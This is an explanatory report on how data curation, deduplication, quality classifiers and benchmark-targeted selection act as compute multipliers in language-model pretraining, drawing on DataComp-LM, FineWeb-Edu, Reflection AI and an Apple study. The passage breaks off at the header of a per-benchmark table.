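# Data curation and synthetic data as compute multipliers: how large the gains are and how they respond to research effort

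## What a compute multiplier is and what data work consists of

A large language model learns by predicting trillions of words of text. Data curation means choosing, cleaning and arranging that text before training. Synthetic data is text that one language model writes for training another. Better text lets a developer train a better model with the same amount of computation, or an equally good model with less. The saving, which has to be measured, might be a tenth of the computation or nine tenths, and it may or may not keep growing as researchers put more effort into improving the data.

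Models read text in tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word. A model's loss is its average error in predicting the next token, so lower is better. Computation comes in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and a rule of thumb gives the number that a training run needs:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. For each token, processing takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more, for a total of six. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 140 billion tokens therefore takes about 6e21 FLOP (6 followed by 21 zeros).

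A fixed compute budget can train a large model on few tokens or a small model on many. Compute-optimal training uses the split that gives the best result for that budget. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (Apple, 2025) treats the pair above, 20 tokens per parameter, as roughly compute-optimal, and also trains a model of the same size on ten times as many tokens. The longer run is over-trained, meaning that a larger model would have made better use of the same compute, but the smaller model costs less to run. According to *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published on Dwarkesh Patel's website, frontier models are over-trained by up to a factor of 100. Both studies measured their multipliers at the compute-optimal split which, by this account, the largest developers avoid.

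### Reading a multiplier off two curves

A compute multiplier is the training compute that a baseline method needs for a given result, divided by the compute that an improved method needs for the same result. For example, if a baseline reaches 50% accuracy on a test at 1e21 FLOP, and the same model reaches 50% at 2.5e20 FLOP when trained on curated data, the multiplier is 4. On a plot of performance against training compute, with compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis, each method gives a rising curve, and the multiplier measures how far the improved method shifts the curve to the left.

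Some papers call this quantity a compute-equivalent gain. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, multiplies the compute spent by the efficiency gain and calls the product effective compute. A developer who keeps the budget at 1e21 FLOP and trains on the curated data has an effective compute of 4e21 FLOP, because the baseline would need that much to do as well.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, explains that a multiplier of 2 lets a company get the same coding score for $5 million instead of $10 million. He reports that frontier companies regularly find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes about 2, and occasionally about 10. These are an executive's round numbers, and he doesn't say how much of the gain comes from data. He adds that companies spend the savings on smarter models, and that the scaling curve is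 a crude average over tasks on which models differ.

Real curves consist of a few noisy points. The experiment on Patel's website measures the multiplier by picking a level of performance that the reference method reaches, finding the least compute at which the candidate's curve reaches it, and dividing the two compute figures. Two of the comparisons required extending a curve past the completed runs, which adds error.

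The multiplier of four applies at one level of performance, though, and the same two methods could differ by a factor of six at 60% accuracy. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) therefore defines the multiplier as a function, f(C), such that the new method trained with compute C/f(C) matches the old method trained with compute C. In the example, f(1e21) = 4. Most papers report a single number, which is f at one chosen value of C.

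A single number describes the whole comparison only if f is constant, meaning that the horizontal gap between the two curves is the same everywhere. If the new curve is steeper, the gap widens with compute. In an invented example, loss above its floor (the error that would remain with unlimited compute) falls in proportion to C^−0.05 on the old data and C^−0.055 on the new, with the same floor for both. Then f grows in proportion to C^(1 − 0.05/0.055), or about 23% for every tenfold increase in compute. A multiplier of 4 at 1e21 FLOP becomes about 7.5 at 1e24.

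Gundlach and colleagues found a much larger difference in slope when they compared the Transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They found almost no difference in slope between a modern Transformer and one with several older components, so a single multiplier is enough to describe that comparison. Their models had fewer than 30 million parameters, so any conclusion about large models is extrapolation. It is just as uncertain how multipliers for data change with scale. Each dataset can have its own slope and its own floor, so a dataset's multiplier means little without the compute level at which it was measured.

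### Why small gains become large multipliers

Researchers often start from a difference in score at equal compute and have to convert it into a horizontal distance. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company's account of its first open-weight language model, gives the conversion for loss. Its engineers fit the baseline's loss as

L(C) = a × C^b + c

where c is the floor and b is a negative exponent. They then work out how much compute the baseline would need to match the loss L of a modified run, and divide by the compute C which that run used:

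multiplier = (1/C) × ((L − c)/a)^(1/b)

If the two runs use equal compute and the new data cuts the loss above the floor to a fraction q of the baseline's, the constants cancel and the multiplier is q^(1/b).

If the loss above the floor is cut by 5%, q = 0.95. With an illustrative exponent of −0.05, the multiplier is 0.95^(−20), or about 2.8. With an exponent of −0.1, the same cut gives a multiplier of 0.95^(−10), or about 1.7. The first multiplier is larger because the first curve is flatter. Ten times the compute lowers its loss above the floor by only 11%, against 21% on the second, so matching a 5% cut takes a much larger increase in compute.

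Accuracy curves can be just as flat. In the Apple study's longer runs, average accuracy on ten standard benchmarks was 63.3% with unfiltered web text and 66.5% with the best selection from that text. The gap is only 3.2 points, but the curves fitted to the study's compute-optimal runs put the same two datasets a factor of 4.7 apart in compute.

A flat curve also magnifies errors. On the curve with exponent −0.05, a 1% error in the loss above the floor changes the multiplier by about 22%. Reflection ignores changes in compute efficiency smaller than 5%, because chance differences between runs can produce them, and on that curve a 5% change corresponds to only a quarter of one percent of the loss above the floor. The multiplier also depends on the estimate of the floor. If the total loss is 2.0 and the floor is 1.5, a drop of 0.025 is a 5% cut in the loss above the floor. With a slightly different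 estimate of the floor, the same drop would be a different percentage and give a different multiplier.

### From web page to training set

Most pretraining text starts on the web. *Towards Next-Generation LLM Training* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes its preparation as a funnel. Operations that need little compute run first, on ordinary processors, and cover all the text. Each stage leaves less text for the next, and the operations that need large models and specialized chips run last, on what remains. Reflection AI published figures for most of the stages behind its model Beam. The figures are self-reported and the company had a product to present, but few developers give this much detail.

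Data work starts with a crawl. Beam's crawl held 245 billion raw pages from commercial suppliers and part of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Text extraction then removes each page's code and layout and keeps the writing. Reflection built its own extractor because open-source tools often corrupt or drop formulas and program code. It then removed exact copies by comparing a short digital fingerprint of each text, which left 97 billion documents.

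Next, a language identifier separates English pages from the rest. Reflection also sorted pages by subject at this stage, separating out mathematics, code and other science and engineering text (STEM) before applying any filters.

Deduplication in the wider sense removes near copies, such as a press release that appears on a hundred news sites with different headers. Exact fingerprints miss these copies, so the usual methods compare overlapping fragments of text, or numerical summaries of meaning, and keep one document from each cluster of similar documents. This step removed about half of all tokens in Beam's pipeline.

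Heuristic filters are simple rules about measurable features, such as the length of a document or the average length of its words. They catch pages that are plainly not prose. Reflection tested many candidate rules on a sample that a language model had graded for quality, and measured how much each rule raised the average grade per unit of text removed. Staff then looked at what the leading candidates would remove before choosing one. The standard thresholds, which many pipelines apply early on, would have deleted between 80% and 88% of the web mathematics, code and STEM text that Reflection ended up using.

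A quality classifier is a small model that scores every remaining document so that the developer can keep the highest-scoring ones. For English web text, Reflection had a strong language model label several hundred thousand documents as worth keeping or not, then trained the classifier to imitate those labels at a fraction of the cost. The labels, and therefore the resulting dataset, reflect somebody's idea of good text. The Apple researchers argue that no such idea is neutral, because there is no sensible way to rank a mathematical proof against a poem or a news article without first saying what the model is for.

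Trillions of tokens left after each stage of Beam's web pipeline, non-English text excluded:

| Stage | English web | STEM | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting by subject | 100.8 | 6.9 | 2.4 | 0.86 |
| Removal of near copies | 47.0 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 0.55 |
| Heuristic filters | 14.9 | 3.4 | 0.96 | 0.30 |
| Quality classifier | 6.7 | 2.3 | 0.46 | 0.30 (no classifier) |

In total, the pipeline kept 9.7 trillion of 111 trillion tokens, just under 9%. The share each stage removes is a poor guide to how much the stage matters, because each filter acts only on what earlier filters have left. Many pipelines run heuristic rules before deduplication, and in that order the same rules would remove a different percentage.

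The developer now sets the mixture, the share of training that each source gets. Beam's mixture was 35% English web, 35% code, 24% STEM and 5% web text in other languages, with a small remainder. The mixture also determines how often text repeats. Reflection had 13.7 trillion unique tokens and trained on 23.8 trillion. The model trained on the code about 2.3 times on average, while part of the multilingual text was not used.

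Developers also choose the order of the training data, which is separate from choosing what to add or remove. Liang and colleagues describe random order as the common practice, but a developer can hold back some material for a later phase, as Reflection did with a two-stage "midtraining" on long documents and checkable problems.

Adding synthetic data is the only step that makes the pool larger. A generator model rewrites existing documents (rephrasing) or composes new ones from prompts. In Nemotron-CC, a public web corpus, 1.9 trillion of the 6.3 trillion tokens are rephrased text. A model rewrote the lowest-quality documents once and the best ones in five styles, which raised the share of good material without new sources. Published multipliers usually exclude the generator's compute.

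### Why training loss cannot rank datasets

A model's loss on its training text is a fair way to compare two architectures trained on the same text, but it can't show which of two datasets is better, because easy text gives a low loss whatever its value. A model trained on millions of near-identical weather bulletins would predict the next bulletin almost perfectly but could do little else. Every filter changes how predictable the remaining text is, so the loss changes even if the model has learned nothing more.

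One remedy is to test all models on the same outside text. Reflection uses fixed collections of web pages and code, removes any overlap with them from the training data, and measures loss in bits per byte, which does not depend on how a model splits text into tokens. It tests each proposed change on a series of models from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters (those used to process a given token), and reports little useful signal below half a billion. Because the final run would repeat some sources many times, Reflection also shrank the data pool for the small models in proportion. Otherwise the small models would have trained only on fresh text, and a very strict filter would have looked better than it is at full size. The method's weakness is that it tends to favor training data that resembles the chosen test text.

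The alternative is benchmark accuracy, the share of questions in a standard test that a model gets right. This is closer to what people want from a model, but it is noisy, and small models often do no better than guessing. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the Apple researchers found that 7 billion parameters and 140 billion tokens was the smallest setting at which models trained on most of the datasets beat chance. They therefore used a two-step scaling law. For each dataset, they trained 53 models, using from 6e18 to 6e21 FLOP, and fitted a curve that predicts loss on each benchmark from model size and training tokens. This loss improves smoothly even where accuracy remains at chance. A second curve converts the loss into accuracy, so the two together predict accuracy at any compute budget. The researchers measured the multiplier as the horizontal gap between the datasets' accuracy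 curves, and repeatedly resampled the fits to show the uncertainty.

Training text may contain benchmark questions and their answers. Developers look for them by matching strings of words, and in one check by the Apple team, removing the matches changed average accuracy by only 0.2 points. But this method cannot detect questions that a generator model has reworded, so the team left Nemotron-CC unchanged.

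Benchmark scores and held-out loss can disagree about which of two methods is better. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, the NeoX model recipe scored below the older GPT-2 recipe on a ten-benchmark average at 1e19 FLOP, yet had a lower loss on held-out web text. The researchers suspect noise in the benchmarks. Some readers may therefore trust the loss more, though it was measured on only one kind of web text.

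### Why the split matters for forecasts

Forecasters commonly divide AI progress into growth in compute and a remainder that they call algorithmic progress. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that this label is misleading because much of the remainder is better data. The distinction matters most for forecasts in which AI systems take over AI research. These forecasts depend on how much efficiency improves with each doubling of research effort (the returns parameter r), which may differ between data work and model recipes. Gundlach and colleagues trace most of the gains they can account for to two changes whose benefit grows with training compute, and faster research alone would not produce gains of that sort. Epoch AI notes that this limit may be weaker for gains from data. In a comment relayed on Patel's website, Ryan Greenblatt observes that automated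 researchers could find many of the past kinds of improvement in pretraining data by trying variants and training test models on them. However, much of that past work consisted of selecting better subsets of the same crawl, and the gains from selecting within a fixed stock of text are limited. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that limits on data would slow an acceleration driven by automated researchers but would not stop it.

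## Controlled experiments on filtering, deduplication and quality classifiers

Measuring the gain from filtering requires training runs that differ only in the filtering. Published models rarely meet this condition, because each developer uses its own architecture, optimizer and budget. Some researchers therefore hold the model recipe fixed and change only which real documents the model trains on. These experiments give the cleanest evidence on data selection, but most report gains in benchmark points, which still have to be converted into compute.

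### The DataComp design

*DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023), a study of image data, provided the template for these experiments. Its entrants all train the same model with the same code and compete on the dataset, whereas machine learning contests usually fix the dataset and compare models. Entrants select any number of examples from a shared pool of 12.8 billion captioned images. The training run always processes the same number of examples, so a selection of 3.2 billion gets four passes and one of 6.4 billion gets two. Entrants can therefore decide how much to discard, which is the most important choice and would have been impossible if every dataset had to be the same size. The best filter raised accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, by 6.9 points over the unfiltered pool.

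Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, applied the design to text. Their pool holds 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl pages collected before 2023. The benchmark has five scales, from a model of 412 million parameters trained on 8.2 billion tokens (2e19 FLOP) to one of 6.9 billion parameters trained on 276 billion (1.1e22 FLOP). Each scale fixes the architecture, training settings and token budget, and provides a random sample of the pool about 57 times as large as that budget. The benchmark scores each trained model on 53 tests. Most comparisons use CORE, the average score on 22 tests that give a steady signal even in small models, rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect result gives 100.

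Testing at several scales lets researchers check whether small experiments predict the results of large ones. Across ten curation methods, CORE scores at 1.4 billion parameters correlated at 0.96 with scores at 6.9 billion, and even scores at 412 million parameters correlated at 0.84. This is good evidence that the ranking of datasets carries over within the tested range, but weaker evidence that the size of the gaps does. Li and colleagues also tested whether a fixed training recipe favors some datasets over others, and found that gains from data were largely independent of the training settings.

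### Testing the pipeline one step at a time

Li and colleagues first trained models on four public datasets. The model trained on RefinedWeb, which contains only web text cleaned with heuristic rules and deduplication, scored highest, at 36.9 on CORE with 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion tokens. The model trained on C4, an older web dataset, scored 34.2. The team adopted RefinedWeb's heuristic rules and then varied the other stages.

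Text extraction mattered a good deal. Many older datasets start from the ready-made text files that Common Crawl supplies. Models with 1.4 billion parameters scored 20.7 when trained on those files, and 24.1 and 24.5 when trained on text from two other extractors. The team chose the extractor that scored 24.1 because it ran eight times as fast as the other.

The largest set of comparisons was of quality filters, again at 1.4 billion parameters. With no filter, the team's reproduction of RefinedWeb scored 27.5. Ranking pages by how likely other pages are to link to them lowered the score to 26.1. Asking a language model whether each document would be helpful raised it to 28.6, and keeping the text that was most predictable to a small language model raised it to 29.0. The best filter, at 30.2, was also one of the simplest, a classifier built with fastText, a library for very small models that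 take words and short word sequences as input.

The team trained that classifier on about 400,000 documents, half labelled good and half labelled ordinary. The ordinary half was a random sample of web text. The good half combined OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers for training assistants, with top-voted answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out that the good half did not come from Wikipedia or books. A document's score therefore measures how much it resembles a helpful answer to a question. The team kept the top 10% of documents to produce the final dataset, DCLM-Baseline, which has 3.8 trillion tokens.

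The choice of good examples for training the classifier mattered as much as the decision to use one. At the 6.9-billion-parameter scale, the question-and-answer examples gave a CORE score of 41.0. A mixture resembling the one behind GPT-3's filter gave 37.5, Wikipedia alone gave 35.7, and a collection of pages linked from Reddit gave 34.7. The last two scores are below the 36.9 of RefinedWeb, which uses no quality classifier. Stricter filtering also helped. Keeping 15% of the documents instead of 10% lowered the score to 39.8, and keeping 20% lowered it to 38.7. Li and colleagues also found that human judgments of quality were of little use for picking good training text. They needed 416 training runs to establish these results, most of which theory would not have predicted.

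Many of the test questions have short answers, so a classifier that favors answers may partly be selecting text that resembles the tests in form. Copied test questions are a less likely explanation, because accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, rose from 51.8% to 52.7% when the team removed passages that overlapped with it.

### The comparison with Llama 3 8B

The best-known result of DataComp-LM is a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 64% on MMLU after training on 2.6 trillion tokens. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% after 15 trillion. Li and colleagues describe their model as performing similarly with 6.6 times less compute. The compute ratio is correct, since Llama 3 8B took about 7.2e23 FLOP to train (6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion) and their model took about 1.1e23 (6 × 7 billion × 2.6 trillion). However, 6.6 is not the compute multiplier from better data.

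Most importantly, Meta heavily over-trained Llama 3 8B, using almost 1,900 tokens per parameter, over 90 times the compute-optimal ratio. At a fixed model size, each doubling of tokens improves scores less than the last. For Li and colleagues' own 7B models, going from 0.14 to 0.28 trillion tokens added 4.8 points on CORE. Going from 0.28 to 2.6 trillion added 8.2 points, or about 2.6 per doubling, even though the longer run also had extra code and mathematics. Meta used most of its compute beyond 2.6 trillion tokens, where each doubling adds even less. If it had stopped at 5 trillion, Llama's training compute would have been 2.2 times that of Li and colleagues' 2.6-trillion-token model, and its scores would probably not have been much lower.

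The two models also differ in other ways. The final DCLM model trained on added code and mathematics datasets and finished on a more strictly filtered mixture, and it is an average of two separately finished runs. It scored slightly lower than Llama 3 8B on all three of the paper's summary measures, so the comparison isn't at equal performance. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their models are weaker at code and mathematics, and Meta may have used some of its compute on abilities the comparison doesn't measure.

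The original DataComp paper reports a similar figure, a ninefold compute saving, but this compares a model trained on the new dataset with a larger model trained on more examples from another dataset. With architecture and compute held equal, the model trained on the new dataset reached 79.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 73.1% for the model trained on the other. This second comparison is a fair test of the data, but it measures a difference in accuracy rather than a compute multiplier.

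### Converting the gains within DataComp-LM

Li and colleagues did not publish compute multipliers, but their scores at two compute-optimal scales allow a rough estimate. RefinedWeb scored 25.1 at 2.4e20 FLOP and 36.9 at 5.7e21, while DCLM-Baseline scored 31.1 and 44.1. If DCLM-Baseline's score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute between those scales, it reaches 36.9 at about 1e21 FLOP, a multiplier of 5.8 over RefinedWeb. The 44.1 may be too high, because the classifier comparison at the same scale, with the same good examples and 10% threshold, gave only 41.0. Using that score lowers the multiplier to 3.7. With only two points per curve, the estimate can't be more precise than a range of about 4 to 6. That range is believable because the Apple study, which fitted its curves to many more runs, found a multiplier of 4.7 for its best selection over unfiltered web text.

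The classifier accounts for less than half of the gap. At the smaller scale, the team's reproduction of RefinedWeb scored 2.4 points above the original, the classifier added another 2.7, and the remaining changes added 0.9. Models trained on RefinedWeb gain about 2.6 points each time compute doubles, so adding the classifier is equivalent to about twice the compute. By the same conversion, better text extraction is equivalent to about 2.5 times the compute, but this is not part of the factor of 4 to 6 because RefinedWeb already used a good extractor.

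### FineWeb-Edu: ratings by a language model

DataComp-LM's classifier learned from examples that people had picked out as good. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues at Hugging Face (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, trained theirs on a language model's ratings instead. They first built FineWeb, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. To test each step, they trained two 1.7-billion-parameter models on each version of the data, using different random samples and initial weights. C4's rule of dropping lines that do not end in punctuation gave the largest gain of any single C4 rule on one benchmark, but it deleted about 30% of all tokens. The team left it out and developed three rules of its own, which together removed 22% of tokens and raised the average score by about one point.

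To select educational text from FineWeb, the team had Llama 3 70B rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5, awarding points criterion by criterion. The prompt specified grade-school and middle-school knowledge because highly technical pages, such as research abstracts, would otherwise have scored highest. To extend the ratings to all 15 trillion tokens, the team fitted a linear regression that predicts a page's rating from a list of numbers that a small existing model produces for the page. Running this classifier over FineWeb took 6,000 H100 GPU-hours. Pages that scored at least 3 became FineWeb-Edu, which has 1.3 trillion tokens, or about 8% of the original.

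After 350 billion training tokens, accuracy on MMLU was 37% with FineWeb-Edu and 33% with FineWeb. On ARC, a set of school science questions, accuracy was 57% with FineWeb-Edu and 46% with FineWeb. Penedo and colleagues also report that the model trained on FineWeb-Edu reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while Matrix, the next-best public dataset on that exam, needed about 300 billion. They describe this as almost 10 times fewer tokens, though the two figures give a ratio of 7.9. Compared with FineWeb, which reached only 33% after 350 billion tokens, the ratio is about 9. The models were the same size, so these ratios also apply to compute.

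These ratios are large for reasons that have little to do with typical performance. Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so 33.6% is near the bottom of the scale, where the curves are almost flat. For a model of this size, 38 billion tokens is close to compute-optimal, and 300 billion is about nine times the optimal number. A developer with a weaker dataset and the same budget would have trained a larger model and needed less compute to catch up. The classifier also selects for what MMLU tests. Averaged over all eight benchmarks, the gain over FineWeb was only about two points. *FineWeb*, Hugging Face's longer account of the project, reports a slight loss on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, so the multiplier on that benchmark is below 1. Stricter thresholds raised the knowledge scores further but significantly lowered those on HellaSwag and on PIQA, a test of physical common sense.

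Li and colleagues trained their own 7B models on both datasets. The model trained on 0.14 trillion tokens of DCLM-Baseline scored 44.1 on CORE and 38.3% on MMLU. The model trained on twice as many tokens of FineWeb-Edu scored 41.9 and 37.3%. DCLM-Baseline's multiplier over FineWeb-Edu is therefore at least 2 at this scale, even on MMLU, the exam that seems to suit FineWeb-Edu best.

### Deduplication

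Deduplication methods differ in what they count as a copy. Fingerprints are enough to find identical documents, but finding a repeated passage inside two otherwise different documents is harder. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) describes how to do this with a suffix array. The software joins all documents into one long sequence and sorts every position in it by the text that starts there. Repeated passages end up next to each other, so the software doesn't have to compare every pair of documents. In the word "banana", for instance, the endings "ana" and "anana" become neighbors because both start with "ana".

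Fuzzy methods also catch near copies. The usual one is MinHash. In FineWeb's version, the software lists every run of five consecutive words in a document and applies 112 different scrambling functions to the list, each time keeping only the smallest resulting number. The more runs two documents share, the more of these numbers agree. The software sorts the 112 numbers into 14 groups of 8 and calls two documents duplicates if all 8 numbers match in any group. For documents with similarity s, the chance of a match is

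1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

The probability that MinHash flags two documents as duplicates is 56% at a similarity of 0.7, 77% at 0.75 and 92% at 0.8. More hash functions would give a sharper cutoff but take more compute. RefinedWeb used 9,000.

Li and colleagues compared a deduplication pipeline that combined MinHash and suffix arrays against a Bloom filter, which keeps a compact record of text fragments already seen. At the largest scale, the two methods gave CORE scores within 0.2 points of each other. The team chose the Bloom filter because it handles very large datasets better.

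Semantic deduplication goes further than other deduplication methods by removing documents that are similar in meaning but worded differently. In Li and colleagues' comparison, the score was 27.1 with it and 27.5 without it. This small difference may be noise, but it gives no sign that semantic deduplication saves compute.

The scope of deduplication mattered much more than the choice of method. Penedo and colleagues first removed near-duplicates across all their snapshots at once, from newest to oldest, because they assumed that more deduplication is always better. This cut the data from 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion, but models trained on it did barely better than models trained on the original text. When they removed near-duplicates only within each snapshot, 20 trillion tokens remained and the scores rose to match RefinedWeb's.

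The Hugging Face researchers looked for the cause in a snapshot from late 2013, where global deduplication had deleted about 90% of the text. They trained one model on the remaining text and another on the deleted text, after removing duplicates within it. The model trained on the deleted text performed better. A page that stays online for years appears in many snapshots, and global deduplication deletes it from the older ones. Many pages full of advertisements or keyword lists appear only once, so they are kept. Global deduplication had therefore raised the share of junk in the older snapshots. The researchers suspect that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing enormous clusters, with hundreds of thousands of copies each, and that removing the last few copies of a page does harm. Several milder forms of global deduplication, applied after each snapshot had been deduplicated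 separately, also lowered the scores. The researchers add that global deduplication might be harmless if better quality filters removed the junk.

None of these experiments gives a compute multiplier for deduplication, and short training runs probably underestimate the benefit because small samples of data contain few of the duplicates that would waste compute in a full-size run. Hugging Face simulated a collection of 20 trillion tokens in which every document appears 100 times. A random sample of 1 billion tokens from it contains almost no repeats. In a sample of 1 trillion tokens, most documents appear several times, and some appear as many as 16 times.

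### Selection methods since 2024

Newer methods have improved on both classifiers by smaller factors, but only Reflection AI's comparison includes a multiplier. Reflection first tested the classifiers on a small set of pages that its staff had chosen as clearly good or clearly bad. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, DCLM's classifier scored 0.65, FineWeb-Edu's scored 0.52 and Reflection's own scored 0.91. Reflection then trained models on the same English web text, sorted into quality tiers by each classifier in turn, with the better tiers repeated on the same schedule. Its classifier gave a multiplier of 1.35 over DCLM's, measured by loss on general web text. Repeating the best tiers up to twice, instead of sampling the retained text evenly, added about 10%. The company reports all these figures about its own product. The training runs are better evidence than the scores on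 the chosen pages, which measure agreement with its own staff's taste and are weak evidence given what Li and colleagues found about human judgments.

Two academic papers from 2026 report gains from filtering. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* applies a further filter to datasets that are already filtered. For models with 1.34 billion parameters, training on the filtered data instead of a random sample raised average accuracy from 55.6% to 58.1% on DCLM and from 53.7% to 55.9% on FineWeb-Edu. A model two and a half times as large, trained on DCLM data with the same filter, scored 61.3%, so the extra size added 3.2 points, compared with 2.5 from the filter. On DCLM data, the filter added 3.3 points on the tasks it targets and only 1.0 on the others. *TBDFiltering* reports significant gains over random selection on eight tasks, for models of several sizes trained on 172 billion tokens.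 Its method also beat FineWeb-Edu-style filtering, but the two used different language models to grade the text, and the paper calls that comparison inconclusive.

*Nemotron-CC* (2024) addresses another weakness of strict filters, that they leave too little text for long runs. A run as long as Llama 3's would have to repeat FineWeb-Edu's 1.3 trillion tokens more than 11 times. Nemotron-CC uses an ensemble of classifiers and keeps more of the crawl, about 4.4 trillion tokens excluding its rephrased text. Reflection's test suggests that an ensemble might help because each classifier misses good documents that another would keep. FineWeb-Edu's classifier had a modest correlation of 0.37 with a strong language model's ranking of about 100 documents, and DCLM's had almost none, at 0.02.

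### Multipliers by step

Each row of the table shows one controlled comparison. Multipliers marked with an asterisk are converted from published scores, and only their rough size is meaningful. Multiplying the rows together would not give a valid total, because the baselines differ and the steps overlap.

| Step | Baseline | Scale | Metric | Multiplier | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better text extraction | Common Crawl's text files | 1.4B parameters, 29B tokens | CORE | about 2.5* | Li and colleagues |
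| fastText quality classifier | Reproduction of RefinedWeb | 1.4B, 29B tokens | CORE | about 2* | Li and colleagues |
| Semantic deduplication | Reproduction of RefinedWeb | 1.4B, 29B tokens | CORE | no gain | Li and colleagues |
| Whole DCLM-Baseline pipeline | RefinedWeb | 6.9B, 138B tokens | CORE | about 4 to 6* | Li and colleagues |
| DCLM-Baseline | FineWeb-Edu | 7B, 280B tokens | CORE and MMLU | at least 2* | Li and colleagues |
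| Educational-value classifier | FineWeb | 1.7B, 350B tokens | MMLU | about 9* | Penedo and colleagues |
| FineWeb-Edu | Matrix | 1.7B, 300B tokens | MMLU | 7.9* | Penedo and colleagues |
| Deduplication within snapshots | Deduplication across all snapshots | 1.7B, 350B tokens | Average of eight tests | higher score, no multiplier | Penedo and colleagues |
| Newer quality classifier | DCLM's classifier | Series of models, 0.3B to 6B active | Loss on web text | 1.35 | Reflection AI |
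| Repeating the best text more often | Even sampling | Same series | Loss on web text | about 1.1 | Reflection AI |

On broad measures, a good classifier gives a compute multiplier of about 2 over carefully cleaned text, and a whole pipeline gives perhaps 5. Multipliers near 10 appear only when the test closely matches what the filter selects for.

### Larger runs and untested tasks

The largest controlled comparison in DataComp-LM used 1.1e22 FLOP. Reflection's Beam took about 3.3e24 to pretrain by the usual approximation, 300 times as much. The supply of text also differs, because DataComp-LM's pool grows with the token budget and is always about 57 times as large, while the real web does not grow with a developer's budget. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, ran the DCLM filters on a sample of the pool and found that 13% of the tokens remained after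 the heuristic rules and 2.1% after the full pipeline. At 2.1%, the benchmark's entrants have just enough text for one pass, so strict filtering never forces them to repeat text. A run as long as Beam's, 23.8 trillion tokens, would repeat DCLM-Baseline about six times. Mohri and colleagues find that unfiltered text eventually wins when the pool is fixed and compute keeps growing, and Reflection found that the best share of text to keep rose with scale. Applying the table's multipliers to frontier budgets therefore requires separate evidence.

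The design also doesn't test interactions between steps, because Li and colleagues had the resources to vary only one step at a time. They had little opportunity to measure how much scores vary between identical runs, so gaps of a few tenths of a point, such as the one for semantic deduplication, may be noise.

A filter can also fail outside the tasks and languages on which researchers tuned it. DataComp-LM and FineWeb both deal with English and test models mostly on academic tasks, before any further training as assistants. DataComp-LM does report that models trained on its dataset still benefit from such training. *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025) reports that, on German web text, a classifier trained on translated DataComp-LM examples produced better models than unfiltered text did, while a classifier based on FineWeb-Edu's idea of textbook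 quality produced no improvement.

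## How the multiplier changes with the benchmark chosen

Developers who choose a filter by training models and comparing their benchmark scores are fitting their data to those benchmarks, whether or not they intend to. Li and colleagues chose the good examples for DCLM-Baseline's classifier in this way. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, a study from Apple, openly selected text for its resemblance to benchmark questions, then measured the gain both on those benchmarks and on others. The results show that a data multiplier depends strongly on the benchmark used to measure it.

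### Selecting text that resembles test questions

The method, benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), starts from example questions and answers in the training portions of benchmarks, which are separate from the questions used for scoring. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists. The researchers ran this model on the examples and on a sample of 10 million documents from the pool.

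The researchers then ranked all 10 million documents by similarity to each example and scored each document by its best rank. A page that closely matches one physics question therefore scores higher than a page that vaguely resembles hundreds of questions. With more than 14,000 examples, a document had to be among the 200 closest to at least one of them to reach the top tenth. Ranking the whole pool this way would have taken too much compute, so the researchers trained a fastText classifier to tell the top tenth of the sample from the rest. They ran the classifier over the pool and kept the highest-scoring 10% of tokens.

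When the researchers replaced the best-rank rule with each document's average relevance to all examples, accuracy on ten benchmarks fell from 62.2% to 58.2%. They also tried a simpler method, a classifier that separates benchmark questions from web pages, and got 59.7%. The classifier told the two apart correctly 99.5% of the time, and the researchers suspect the task was too easy for it to learn anything useful about web text.

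They applied BETR to two pools: Nemotron-CC, which is partly rephrased, and DCLM-RefinedWeb, which holds 24 trillion tokens of lightly filtered web text. From each pool they built two datasets, Target-Core, aimed at ten standard benchmarks they call Core, and Target-Noncore, aimed at 39 other benchmarks. (Core is a different set from the 22 tests behind DataComp-LM's CORE score.) For comparison, they also trained models on the unfiltered pools and on text selected by DCLM-Baseline's method. In total they trained over 500 models and fitted accuracy curves from 1e19 to 1e22 FLOP.

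On the ten Core benchmarks, Target-Core's multiplier over DCLM-Baseline was 1.8 in the DCLM-RefinedWeb pool and 2.5 in the Nemotron-CC pool. The study's abstract gives 2.1, roughly the average of the two. Target-Core's multiplier over no filtering was 4.7 in both pools. DCLM-Baseline's own multiplier over no filtering was 2.6 in DCLM-RefinedWeb, fairly close to the factor of about 2 that DataComp-LM's scores imply for its classifier.

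### One dataset, ten multipliers

The average hides a wide spread. The table gives multipliers over the unfiltered Nemotron-CC pool, each from curves fitted to a single benchmark.

| Benchmark | What it tests | DCLM-Baseline | Target-Noncore | Target-Core |
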